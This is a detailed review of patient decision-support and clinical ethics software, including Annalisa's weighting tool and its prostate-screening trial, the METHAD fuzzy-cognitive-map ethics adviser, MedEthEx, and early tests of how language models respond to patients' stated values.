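The best-documented tools of this kind use Annalisa, software that Dowie, Kjer Kaltoft and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Towards generic online multicriteria decision support in patient-centred health care*. Its screen shows the weights, evidence and totals together, and the user sets each weight by dragging a bar. The developers call the result an opinion and expect the patient to discuss it with a clinician before deciding. They accept some loss of rigour to make the software quick to use.

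*Translating the results of Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dowie and Kaltoft, 2019) gives the example of a woman with heavy menstrual bleeding who can have either a hormone-releasing coil or a procedure that destroys the lining of the womb. She rates seven criteria for importance, each out of 10, and the software converts her ratings into percentage weights. Avoiding hormones gets a weight of 20%, compared with 40% in an earlier survey of other women. The procedure scores higher either way, by 84 to 36 with her weights and by 88 to 16 with the survey's.

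In the same paper's tool for prostate cancer screening, the weights hardly affect the result. One man's weights give totals of 99.98 for no screening and 99.21 and 98.91 for two screening programmes, and the average man's weights produce the same ranking. A man could adjust the sliders without learning that they make almost no difference, which is another reason to show him which weights, if any, would change the ranking.

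The developers also have rules about who may change the scores and weights. In *The Future of Health Is Self-Production and Co-Creation* (2018), Dowie and Kaltoft describe a tool that people can use at home to decide whether to see their doctor about statins. If patient and doctor then open it together in the surgery, the doctor may correct an evidence score based on what they know about the patient, and the software logs the change, but the doctor may not supply a "better" set of weights. Patients themselves score the burden of treatment, on which they are the experts.

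### A disagreement with a guideline

These tools are tested most sharply when they contradict official advice. Patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve can have open-heart surgery or a less invasive procedure called TAVI, in which doctors insert a new valve through an artery. The evidence behind a 2016 guideline in the BMJ showed that TAVI reduced deaths by about 3% and bleeding by 24%, but increased the need for a pacemaker by about 15%. The guideline strongly recommended surgery for patients under 65, because nobody knew how long TAVI valves would last and younger people might especially want to avoid a second valve replacement.

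In *From Rapid Recommendation to Online Preference-Sensitive Decision Support*, Dowie and Kaltoft (2018) entered the guideline's evidence into the decision tool Annalisa. Seven of the ten criteria had evidence scores that users could not edit, and patients scored the other three themselves. With one set of weights they considered reasonable, the tool favoured transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI) for a patient under 65. They object that a strong recommendation, which by definition suits most informed patients, leaves the rest without support.

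That is a fair objection to the panel's assumption about what younger patients want. But the panel was also responding to missing evidence, which weights cannot supply. If nobody knows how often a valve fails after 15 years, someone has to enter a guess, and the calculation then multiplies that guess by the weight the patient chose. Dowie and Kaltoft partly address this by converting the guideline's four grades of certainty into numbers from 0.1 to 1 and showing a second, adjusted pair of totals. They concede that the particular numbers are debatable.

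Dowie and Kaltoft expect critics to call this kind of scoring reductionist. Their best reply is that guideline panels and doctors combine evidence with values too, but do so by "considering" everything together, so that nobody can check how much each factor counted. They also want researchers to compare the tools with what happens in real consultations, and not with an ideal. (Dowie has a financial interest in commercial use of Annalisa.)

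### Ethical principles as criteria

*Towards Integrating the Principlist and Casuist Approaches to Ethical Decisions via Multi-Criterial Support* (Kaltoft, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to an ethical dilemma. At their first meeting, a close relative of a seriously ill patient asks a nurse about the prognosis. The nurse can disclose it fully or deny having any significant information. The criteria are the four principles of principlism plus truth-telling and confidentiality. The nurse scores how well each option satisfies each criterion in this case, weights the criteria, and sees which option scores higher overall. The software shows the effect of a change only after the nurse confirms the change.

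The six principles came from an earlier study by Page, whose participants weighted them in the abstract. On average, they gave nonmaleficence 25% and each of the others between 12% and 16%. Page then asked them to judge four specific cases and found no significant correlation between their weights and their judgements. Kaltoft and colleagues respond that people should set the weights afresh for each case. This makes sense because confidentiality matters more when the secret is a terminal prognosis than when it is the time of a scan. But if the weights change with each case, a hospital could not collect one set from its staff and apply it to every patient. Any ethics adviser that learns fixed weights from past cases has the same problem.

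The example is deliberately simple, but it shows that the method can recommend only options that someone has entered, however the goals are weighted. The obvious course is for the nurse to ask the patient's permission first, but that isn't on the list.

### Trials

The largest trial of Annalisa found that the choice of criteria could matter a great deal. In *The Role of Personalised Choice in Decision Support*, Salkeld, Cunich and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 1,447 Australian men aged 40 to 69 to one of two online versions, both of which advised on whether to have the blood test for prostate cancer. The fixed version used five criteria: loss of lifetime, needless biopsy, and urinary, bowel and sexual problems. The other let men choose from these and five more: loss of health, overdiagnosis, the burden of treatment, the burden on carers, and regret.

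| | Five fixed criteria | Choice of up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| Software favoured the test | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Average weight on survival | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Self-rated decision quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Likely to see a doctor about the test, before | 60.8% | 58.1% |
| Likely to see a doctor about the test, after | 59.5% | 68.3% |

The researchers assigned the men at random, so the two groups should have held similar values. Yet the software advised most of one group to have the test and nearly all of the other group not to. The designers who chose the criteria therefore influenced the advice more than most patients could have by moving a slider.

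Salkeld's team see the results as support for letting people choose their criteria, noting that the advice in the second group was closer to what the men intended to do. But this compares group percentages, and the 62% whom the software advised to have the test need not be the same men as the 68% who meant to pursue it. About 60% of all the men leaned towards the test before they started, so any criteria that favoured it would have looked like a better match. The gain in decision quality was statistically significant but tiny. The abstract reports no difference in intentions, but the results section reports a significant one after the men used the software (p = 0.005). The researchers did not check whether the men went on to have the test.

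Both groups used Annalisa, so the trial could not show whether the software is better than an ordinary consultation. A related method has been compared with usual care. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) describes a trial of two decision aids for pregnant women who had previously had a caesarean. *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making* reports that the computerised decision-analysis tool improved the women's knowledge and lowered their scores for decisional conflict, a measure of how unsure people feel about a choice, by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.9). That is a modest benefit, and feeling surer is different from getting advice that fits one's values.

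### Three ways to obtain weights

Annalisa's sliders are the quickest method. The patient rates the importance of each goal, and the software turns the ratings into percentages. The drawback is that the patient doesn't have to choose between goals and can rate them all as extremely important.

In swing weighting, the patient imagines a treatment that is as bad as possible on every criterion and picks the improvement they would most want. That improvement gets 100 points, and the patient rates the others against it, so that 50 points means half as important. In a discrete choice experiment, the patient chooses repeatedly between imaginary treatments, and a statistician works out which weights best explain the choices.

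Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, had 307 people with lung cancer in Italy and Belgium do both tasks. The average weights for the Italian patients were:

| Improvement in treatment | Choice experiment | Swing weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival, from 10% to 40% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
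| Risk of extreme tiredness, from 60% to 10% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Risk of lasting skin problems, from 40% to 10% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Hair loss, from complete to none | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Treatment by mouth instead of a 24-hour infusion | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The same people appear to hold quite different values depending on how the researchers asked. In Carla's example, a survival weight of 0.63 would favour option A, and 0.33 would favour option B. Dividing each weight by its range converts the weights into a trade-off. One extra percentage point of survival is worth accepting six to seven extra percentage points of risk of extreme tiredness according to the choice experiment, but only about three according to swing weighting.

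*Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* (Whichello, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found an even wider gap when it surveyed 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about glucose monitors. The most important feature had 14.9 times the weight of the least important in the choice experiment, but only 1.4 times in swing weighting, where more than 55% of participants gave at least two features the same number of points. Participants rated the choice experiment easier to understand (4.7 out of 6, against 3.9 for swing weighting), and fewer dropped out during it (101 against 165). The lung cancer patients found the two methods about equally easy.

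Both teams prefer choice experiments. They suspect that swing weighting understates the differences between features because giving points to one doesn't leave fewer for the others, so people score them all generously. When Veldwijk's team asked 14 of the patients to divide a fixed 100 points, the weights moved closer to those from the choice experiment, though 14 people are too few to settle the question. Choice experiments could also exaggerate the differences, since people facing a complicated choice may look only at the feature they care about most. Whichello and colleagues checked for this and found only 19 participants who always chose the best level of a single feature.

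The average weights in Salkeld's ten-criterion group ranged only from 0.10 to 0.15, as we would expect if sliders have the same flattening effect.

Dowie and Kaltoft reply that choice experiments and swing weighting are impractical for an individual in a normal appointment. They are largely right about standard choice experiments, because their statistical analysis requires many respondents. But some tools adapt the questions to one person. *Patient-centered recruitment and retention for a randomized controlled study* describes PreProCare, which asks a man with prostate cancer to rate features of treatment, then offers him choices based on his ratings. It prints his top five priorities for him to share with his doctor. This takes about 30 minutes, which is too long for most appointments but feasible at home.

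Whichever method a designer uses, the software could translate the weights into a trade-off and ask the patient to confirm it: "You would accept a three-point higher risk of extreme tiredness for a one-point better chance of surviving five years. Is that right?" A patient can answer that more easily than she can judge whether a weight of 0.33 is correct.

### Weights without ranges

A weight means little unless the patient knows how much the options differ. Suppose 80% of patients on one drug and 78% on another are alive after five years, and Carla keeps her weight of 0.7 on survival. If the software scores the better drug 1 for survival and the worse one 0, the first drug gets 0.7 from survival alone, and the second can't get more than 0.3 in total, however gentle it is. If the scale instead runs from nobody surviving to everybody surviving, survival separates the drugs by only 0.7 × 0.02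 = 0.014, and a slightly better quality of life would put the second drug ahead. The choice of scale can therefore change the ranking even when Carla's values and the evidence stay the same. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns about this property of weighted averages.

Swing weighting and choice experiments avoid the problem by stating the best and worst levels in the question, but a slider labelled "survival" doesn't show them. Dowie and Kaltoft address this by rescaling the scores, giving the best option on each criterion a 1 and expressing the others as a proportion of it. This can introduce another distortion. Scores of 98% and 96% become 1 and 0.98, while scores of 4% and 2% become 1 and 0.5, so at the same weight the second two-point gap counts about 25 times as much as the first. A better remedy is to put the range on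 the slider, for example by asking how important it is to raise the chance of being alive in five years from 78% to 80%.

### Overlapping goals and outright refusals

Adding up scores also goes wrong when several criteria measure the same thing. Suppose Carla gives 70 points to survival, 20 to quality of life and 10 to low burden, and option A wins. A designer then replaces "low burden" with three criteria: few hospital visits, little travel and little time off work. Each option gets its old burden score on all three, and Carla gives each criterion 10 points. The points now add up to 120, the weight on survival falls from 0.70 to 0.58, and option B wins by 0.65 to 0.61.

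The multimorbidity tool counts some benefits twice. Its default criteria include both quality-adjusted life years, which the software calculates partly from the patient's mobility, and a separate measure of function, such as how far the patient can walk in six minutes. A treatment that helps someone walk therefore improves both scores. The criteria in the prostate trial also overlapped, since men could select "loss of health" as well as urinary, bowel and sexual problems. Letting patients drop criteria solves this only partly at best, because nearly half of the men who could do so kept all ten.

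The most serious fault is that a large gain on one criterion can make up for a harm that the patient would refuse outright. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who will not accept a blood transfusion might choose between an operation that requires one, which scores 0.9 on survival and 0 on avoiding blood, and a drug that scores 0.6 and 1. If she gives survival a weight of 0.8 and avoiding blood a weight of 0.2, the operation scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.68. She could prevent this by giving avoiding blood more than half of the total weight, because no advantage in survival could then outweigh it, but a row of sliders would not show her that threshold. The same flaw appears in the nurse's dilemma, where a high enough score for beneficence would justify breaching the patient's confidentiality.

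In *The Future of Health Is Self-Production and Co-Creation*, Dowie and Kaltoft defend adding up a treatment's gains and losses. They say that methods which don't let gains offset losses fail key requirements for following patients' preferences. They have a point about arbitrary limits, since a rule that excluded any drug with more than a 5% risk of nausea would reject one that doubled survival but had a 6% risk, and most patients would want to hear about that drug.

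Software can handle a true refusal differently, before any scoring begins, by asking whether the patient would refuse anything and removing those options. Annalisa's rules already let a doctor remove an option that is medically unsafe for the patient. The software should ask only after the patient has seen what they would give up by refusing, because some refusals are not firm, as Boone and colleagues found in their bowel scan study. For the same reason, it should keep the removed options in a separate list so the patient can restore them.

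## Ethics advisers that take patient autonomy as an input

Sliders and weights make sense only if the patient's wishes should decide the matter. Sometimes that is in doubt because the patient is a child, is unconscious or cannot follow what the doctor is saying. Hospitals refer the hardest of these cases to a clinical ethics committee. Software that advises on them must consider both what the patient wants and how much those wishes should count, so it needs an autonomy input, such as a rating of the patient's decision-making capacity.

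The best-documented example is METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor), which a team at the Technical University of Munich built as a proof of concept. Meier, Hein and colleagues designed it to answer one question, whether doctors should carry out or continue a particular treatment for a particular patient (*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, 2022). The university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence lists the project as finished (*METHAD*, 2024).

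### What the user enters

A doctor or nurse answers up to 20 questions, alone or with the patient. The first questions cover the patient's health and what would probably happen without the treatment, because an extra month of life can be a marginal gain for one patient and a great one for another. The rest are based on three of the four principles of principlism.

| Principle | Main entries |
|---|---|
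| Beneficence | Expected gain in length and quality of life, and how likely each gain is; a slider between a longer life and a better one |
| Nonmaleficence | Possible loss of length or quality of life, and how likely each loss is; the patient's willingness to take the risk |
| Autonomy | Whether the patient is an adult; decisional capacity; any advance directive and how well it fits the case; a surrogate's view and how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes |

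The expected gain in life expectancy is a medical prediction. The slider and the willingness to take risks are value inputs. For instance, dialysis prolongs life but makes it less pleasant, so a patient who moves the slider towards quality of life should get less encouragement to start it. The ratings of capacity, the directive's fit and the surrogate's knowledge are autonomy inputs, which indicate how closely the advice should follow the patient's wishes but not what those wishes are.

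Quality of life is harder to classify because the entry looks like a fact but depends on how the patient experiences illness. METHAD's users can take a score from whichever standard questionnaire suits the disease. Meier and colleagues warn that people who have never lived with a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have. A nurse who fills in this entry for a disabled patient without asking them could enter too low a score and make a worthwhile treatment look pointless.

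The capacity question has four answers: not capable, marginally capable, moderately capable and fully capable. Clinicians normally have to make a yes-or-no judgement, and the two middle answers are an experiment. The team added them because patients who lack capacity can often still express preferences, and a growing number of ethicists think these should be given some weight. A man with dementia who keeps saying that he doesn't want an operation would have some influence on the advice, even though he can't legally refuse.

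The scale could also work against patients. Suppose a woman has the capacity to refuse an operation, but her doctor finds her reasoning odd and enters "moderately capable". METHAD would then give her refusal less weight, even though it is legally binding. A safer design would reserve the middle steps for patients who have already failed the yes-or-no assessment of capacity.

If capacity is impaired, the user turns to other evidence of the patient's wishes. An advance directive comes first, and doctors should normally follow a valid one. But directives are often vague or concern a different situation, so the user rates how well the instructions fit the decision. The surrogate's view comes next, and it should count for more the better the surrogate knows what the patient would have wanted. If nobody knows the patient's wishes, only the entries on benefit and harm should matter. Meier and colleagues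 expected the software to learn this order from examples instead of programming it as fixed rules.

### How the map turns entries into advice

METHAD calculates its advice with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something people can name, such as decisional capacity or the principle of autonomy. Each node has a value between 0 and 1. Arrows between the nodes have strengths, usually from −1 to 1, and a positive arrow raises the value of the node it points to while a negative one lowers it. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 arrows. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists the direct inputs to the autonomy node, which include the patient's age, capacity, written preference and surrogate.

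The software updates all the nodes in rounds. A standard form of the rule, as given in *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), is

new *A*ᵢ = *f*(*A*ᵢ + Σ *A*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵢ),

where *A*ᵢ is the node's current value, *A*ⱼ is the value of a node that influences it, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the arrow between them. The sum covers all such nodes. The function *f* is an S-shaped curve, such as *f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The software repeats the calculation until the values stop changing and then reads the output node, where 0 means strongly against the treatment and 1 means strongly for it. Meier and colleagues count 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat.

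A small map might have two inputs, "large medical benefit" and "competent refusal", both fixed at 1. The benefit has a strength of 0.4 and the refusal has a strength of −0.2. If the output node starts at 0.5, its first total is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7, which the curve turns into 0.67. The next two rounds give 0.70 and 0.71, after which the value barely moves, and the advice is to treat. If the user enters the same information about the patient but the refusal has a strength of −1, the output settles at 0.47 and the advice is not to treat.

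*METHAD*, the project website of Meier, Hein and colleagues, plots the actual calculation for three cases. In one, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment with minimal risks. The enormous medical benefit produces a spike in the early rounds, but the final output is against treating, once the effects of the refusal and the patient's full capacity have spread through the map. Only the settled value is the advice, since the early rounds are intermediate steps in the calculation.

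In another case, the parents of a 10-year-old with leukaemia want to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects, although the prognosis is very good. The output favours continuing chemotherapy. In the third case, a patient with limited capacity requests a treatment that would make her life worse and probably wouldn't prolong it, and the output is against giving it.

### Learning the strengths from past cases

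The team could have set the 54 strengths by hand, but used a genetic algorithm, a search method inspired by evolution. It works as follows:

1. Generate a pool of random guesses, each a complete set of connection strengths.
2. Run the training cases through the map with each set, and compare the outputs with the answers that ethicists gave.
3. Keep the sets that come closest and combine them to breed a new generation.
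4. Make random changes at intervals, so that the pool keeps some variety.
5. Stop when the results are good enough or have stopped improving.

The answers came from published collections of clinical ethics cases. When a book gave no preferred solution, ethicists at the team's institute decided what an ethics committee would most likely recommend. The team rejected court judgments as a source because law and ethics can diverge, and public surveys because real cases have too much detail for a questionnaire. They also added copies of cases, each with one entry changed, to help the algorithm learn which entries should affect the advice.

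This procedure determines how much control a user has. In Annalisa, the decision tool described earlier, patients set the weights of their goals. In METHAD, patients can say that they prefer a better life to a longer one, and a doctor can record that they are fully competent, but neither can set how much weight autonomy gets against medical benefit. The genetic algorithm has already set that weight using other people's verdicts. Programmers can edit the connections, and Meier and colleagues suggest doing so to suit local law and culture, but this gives control to a hospital or a developer.

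There is a case for not letting users set the weight an ethics adviser gives to patient autonomy. A doctor who could lower it whenever a patient disagreed would have too much power, and a competent patient's right to refuse shouldn't depend on a setting. Page found in *The four principles* that abstract weights didn't match actual judgements, which is also a reason to learn the balance from cases. But users should at least be able to see what balance the training produced.

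Because the map's nodes have names, ethicists can inspect the strengths and check whether they make sense. It is less clear what a patient would learn from them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a case in which the node for following the patient's best interest was almost at 1, while autonomy was at about 0.2 and beneficence at about 0.1. A patient could see from those numbers which nodes were active, but the software does not precisely define "best interest" or "autonomy", and the patient may understand these terms quite differently.

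### How often METHAD agrees with ethicists

Meier and colleagues had only 69 cases, so they tested METHAD by threefold cross-validation. They trained the map on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this for three different splits, each with the same mix of case types. Because a genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten maps for each split and averaged the results.

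| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
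| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The outputs differed from the ethicists' answers by 0.11 on average in training and 0.23 in testing. Agreement and average deviation measure different things. If the ethicists' answer is 0.6 and the output is 0.45, the deviation is small but the case counts as a disagreement. If the answer is 1.0 and the output is 0.55, the case counts as an agreement even though the output is nearly neutral.

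The fall from 92% to 75% is expected for a map with 54 adjustable strengths and so few cases to learn from, because it will fit some quirks of those cases. The 75% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always gave the more common of the two possible answers would be right at least half the time. The three mental health cases are far too few to measure performance in psychiatry, where disputes about decisional capacity are common. This is a serious gap for software that relies on a capacity rating.

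The team considers the results promising for a first attempt and estimates that hundreds more cases would be needed. In *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) suggest using such a system for teaching and informal guidance.

### The failure on competent refusals

Early versions of METHAD did badly on one type of case, where a competent patient refuses a highly beneficial treatment. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion. For fully competent patients in these cases, the output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. If the ethicists' answer was 0.1, the output would have been between 0.4 and 0.7, and the upper part of that range amounts to advice to treat the patient against their will.

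Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, explains why the genetic algorithm did not learn that a competent refusal overrides everything else. Patients usually want treatments that offer large benefits and little risk, so autonomy and medical benefit supported the same decision in most training cases. The algorithm could match nearly all the answers by relying on benefit, and the data contained too few refusals for it to learn the exception.

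The team fixed this by adding altered cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. Refusals then had the highest agreement of any category in testing, at 92%. Some of the remaining errors may concern patients whose capacity was in doubt, since the category is not limited to competent patients.

The repair worked, but it shows how much the choice of training cases matters. The team strengthened autonomy by adding more cases decided in its favor. Someone who preferred a more paternalistic adviser could do the opposite, and users would see no difference on the screen. It is also odd to have software learn from examples something that everyone involved already knew. Meier and colleagues describe a competent patient's right to refuse as enshrined in law. A simple check before the calculation could stop the software from recommending treatment that a competent adult has refused. The map would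 then be used only for cases in which there is something to weigh.

### An earlier adviser with a rule for refusals

An older system, MedEthEx, came close to doing this. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (*An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006) built it for a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has rejected a recommended treatment. The health professional may not force treatment and must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

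The autonomy input is the professional's judgement of whether the refusal is fully autonomous. For it to be so, the patient must understand the situation well enough and be sufficiently free of external pressure, such as a lack of money, and of internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fear. The professional then scores each option from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The scores below are listed in that order. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 possible cases.

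| Refused treatment and reason | Accept | Try again | Ethically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection; long-held religious belief | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a passing virus; false rumours about its safety | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months; patient is convinced he has no cancer | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again |
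| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth; patient is resigned to being an outcast | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again |

A method called inductive logic programming searched these examples for rules that fitted all the answers. It found that the professional should try again only if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or give up a major benefit. The professional should therefore accept a fully autonomous refusal, however much harm follows.

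Anderson and colleagues considered fixed weights too crude for this, and their own cases confirm it. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. For the antibiotic, accepting is right. It is better by 3 points on autonomy and worse by 4 on each of the other duties, so a weighted sum favors it only if 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*, which means *a* must be more than a third larger than *n* + *b*. For the chemotherapy, trying again is right, which requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *a* must be smaller than *n* + *b*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. The weighted scores in the previous section had the same problem, since a large gain in survival could outweigh a refusal of blood.

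METHAD's map is more flexible than a weighted sum because its intermediate nodes and S-shaped curves let one entry change the effect of another. In principle it could approximate the MedEthEx rule, but training is not guaranteed to find that approximation.

MedEthEx also has a weakness, because nearly everything depends on the professional's judgement of autonomy. Internal constraints can disqualify a patient's refusal. One such constraint is having values that will probably change over time, which a doctor could suspect of almost anyone who disagrees. The consequences of a mistake are at least limited, since a patient wrongly judged less than fully autonomous has to sit through another conversation, whereas a mistake in METHAD could support treating someone by force.

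### Objections to METHAD

The American Journal of Bioethics published a series of commentaries alongside the METHAD paper. One of them, *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022), argues that METHAD can at best match ethics committees, because its training data consist of human verdicts and nothing in that data would reveal the committees' mistakes. Software that reads scans can outperform radiologists because later events show which patients had cancer, including those whose cancers the radiologists missed.

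Meier and colleagues accept that committee decisions are not objectively correct, and say they aim to reproduce the advice that committees typically give. This could still help a ward that needs an answer before the committee next meets. But "accuracy" is a misleading word for the 75%, which measures agreement with a group of ethicists.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also think that the training cases were too easy. Most people agree that a painful operation is worth it if it will very probably save someone's life. It is much harder to decide whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life, as in the dispute over the British baby Charlie Gard. A balance that works in easy cases may be wrong for cases like this. The project's original plan supports their suspicion, since the IEAI page describes test cases with a "common understanding"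 of which solutions are permissible.

The same commentators think METHAD would be more useful for making disagreements explicit. Committee members often have strong intuitions without knowing how much each consideration contributed to them. If the software showed that its advice depended on giving autonomy a certain weight, a committee that rejected the advice could explain that it gave more weight to beneficence. The software could also present two conclusions, one for each way of weighing the principles. These changes would let users see the autonomy weight and how changing it would affect the advice, neither of which the current interface shows.

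Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, point out that many of the entries are subjective, so two clinicians could enter different numbers for the same patient and get different advice. The study of 69 cases did not measure this, because the team used one set of entries for each case. An easy test would be to have two people enter the same cases independently, and this should be done before any clinical trial.

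They also believe that METHAD leans towards intervention, partly because it has no neutral result. The lack of a neutral zone matters more than counting exactly 0.5 as approval, since outputs will rarely land on 0.5. The average deviation on new cases is 0.23, so an output of 0.6 is weak evidence that ethicists would favour treatment, and the software should report anything near the middle as undecided. Meier and colleagues do point out that the number helps users spot borderline cases. Coin and Dubljević add that beneficence and nonmaleficence both measure outcomes, which may give consequences too much influence compared with other moral considerations. The early failure on refusals is consistent with that concern, although the team's explanation, that there were too few examples, is enough to account for it.

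### Leaving out justice

METHAD omits the fourth principle, justice. Meier and colleagues explain that philosophers disagree about what a fair distribution of healthcare is, and that countries distribute it differently, as their rules for allocating intensive care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Any formula for justice would have built one political view into the software. The user therefore has to decide questions of justice separately, such as whether a treatment costs too much.

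Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, reject this. They argue that social and economic circumstances are closely connected to the other considerations, and that an algorithm that ignores justice is unethical. They also want patients, families and communities to help decide what data such systems are trained on.

"Unethical" is too strong a word for METHAD's omission of justice, which is an openly stated limitation of a prototype. In many individual cases, such as when a competent patient refuses treatment, the distribution of resources hardly matters. But if two patients need the last intensive care bed, leaving out justice could lead METHAD to recommend admitting both. A warning on the results screen that the advice ignores cost, scarcity and the needs of other patients would solve part of the problem. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical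 ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review, found that the wider debate had also neglected justice so far, along with explicability and the interaction between humans and machines.

Other critics doubted that anyone needed METHAD. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou called it a classic example of "technical sweetness", something engineers build because they find the problem attractive. In their reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), Meier and his co-authors separate criticism of how they developed METHAD from the broader question of whether hospitals should use such systems at all. They had left that question open in the original paper. There, they expected software to support human judgement for the time being, but also imagined it replacing people in some settings, such as emergencies with more moral decisions than humans could handle. Rahimzadeh and colleagues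 doubt that such a time will come.

### Comparison with chatbots

ChatGPT appeared eight months after METHAD and lets users describe a case instead of providing a list of 20 entries. Meier's 2026 article compares the two approaches using a case that other researchers had given to ChatGPT in 2023. In that case, a woman in labour at 36 weeks refuses a caesarean section, although a complication could endanger her and the baby.

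ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well but made grave mistakes about autonomy and non-maleficence. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also treated overriding her refusal for her own sake as equivalent to overriding it for the baby's. In Meier's view, a competent adult may refuse treatment if she alone bears the consequences, so only the risk to the baby could justify overriding her. METHAD had trouble with the same kind of case, though it works in a completely different way.

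That test is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, which are far more capable, and Meier acknowledges that one model's faults need not recur in its successors. He also considers a numerical comparison difficult because the inputs and outputs are so different. His points about design have aged better:

| | METHAD | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Up to 20 numerical entries | A description in words |
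| Output | A number from 0 to 1 | An explanation, often without a definite recommendation |
| What a user can inspect | Named nodes and the strengths between them | A stated justification, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer |

A chatbot can take in details that METHAD has no entry for, such as a patient's wish to live until a grandchild is born. But it may not show how much weight it gave them, and any explanation it gives when asked is not conclusive evidence of that weight. With METHAD, an ethicist can trace an output back through the map, though only for the considerations its designers included.

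Meier's ideal system would give a definite numerical judgement and justify it in words. The justification would have to describe the actual calculation, because a chatbot that persuasively defended METHAD's number without using the map would only make a hidden value judgement look well reasoned. For now, he recommends using both kinds of system to teach and practise moral reasoning, and would leave real decisions to people.

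## Telling a language model what the patient values

A patient can tell a chatbot about a wish that no slider covers, such as staying well enough to attend a daughter's wedding in June. The drawback is that the software has no set parameter for that wish. Under the threshold rule, raising the ratio of harms always lowers the threshold by a known amount. A language model doesn't follow such a rule unless someone asks it to, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how much a stated value changes the advice.

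### Four ways to state a value

| Route | Who usually writes it | Example for the man with the raised prostate blood test |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Developer, vendor or hospital | "Avoid invasive procedures where possible." |
| Patient statement | Patient, or a clinician on the patient's behalf | "My brother nearly died of an infection after a biopsy." |
| Numeric trade-off | Anyone who has worked out a ratio | "A missed cancer is five times as bad as a needless biopsy." |
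| Worked examples | Developer | Two earlier cases, showing how the advice should differ between a patient who fears cancer and one who fears infection |

System instructions are text that the model receives before the conversation begins, and the user usually can't see them.

All four routes add words to the model's input. The model writes its answer a fragment at a time, calculating which continuations are likely given all the text so far. The patient's sentence affects that calculation, but so do the medical details, the system instructions and whatever the model learned in training. This process does not guarantee that a stronger statement will have a stronger effect, or that the explanation will match the recommendation. For example, a model can write "since you would rather avoid procedures" and then give the advice it would have given anyone.

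Steerability is how far a model's recommendations change in the requested direction when a user states different values. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a steerable benchmark as one that tests a model across a spectrum of attributes and the trade-offs between them. In a clinic, the size of the change matters as well as its direction. The model's predicted probabilities should stay the same when the stated values change.

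### An experiment with patient statements

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) is the most direct test of the second route. Its cases came from 98,759 notes by community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators who look after patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. A program searched the notes for signs of a preference-sensitive decision and turned the best candidates into 22 short case descriptions, two of which Basu used. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

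Each of the two vignettes ended with one of 13 lines. The control line said that the patient had stated no preferences. The other 12 gave two opposing preferences on each of six topics: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional treatment. On risk, for example, one patient was willing to take higher risks for a chance of a better outcome, and the other wanted the safest option even if it might help less. Basu gave every combination once to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, for a total of 104 trials (2 × 13 × 4).

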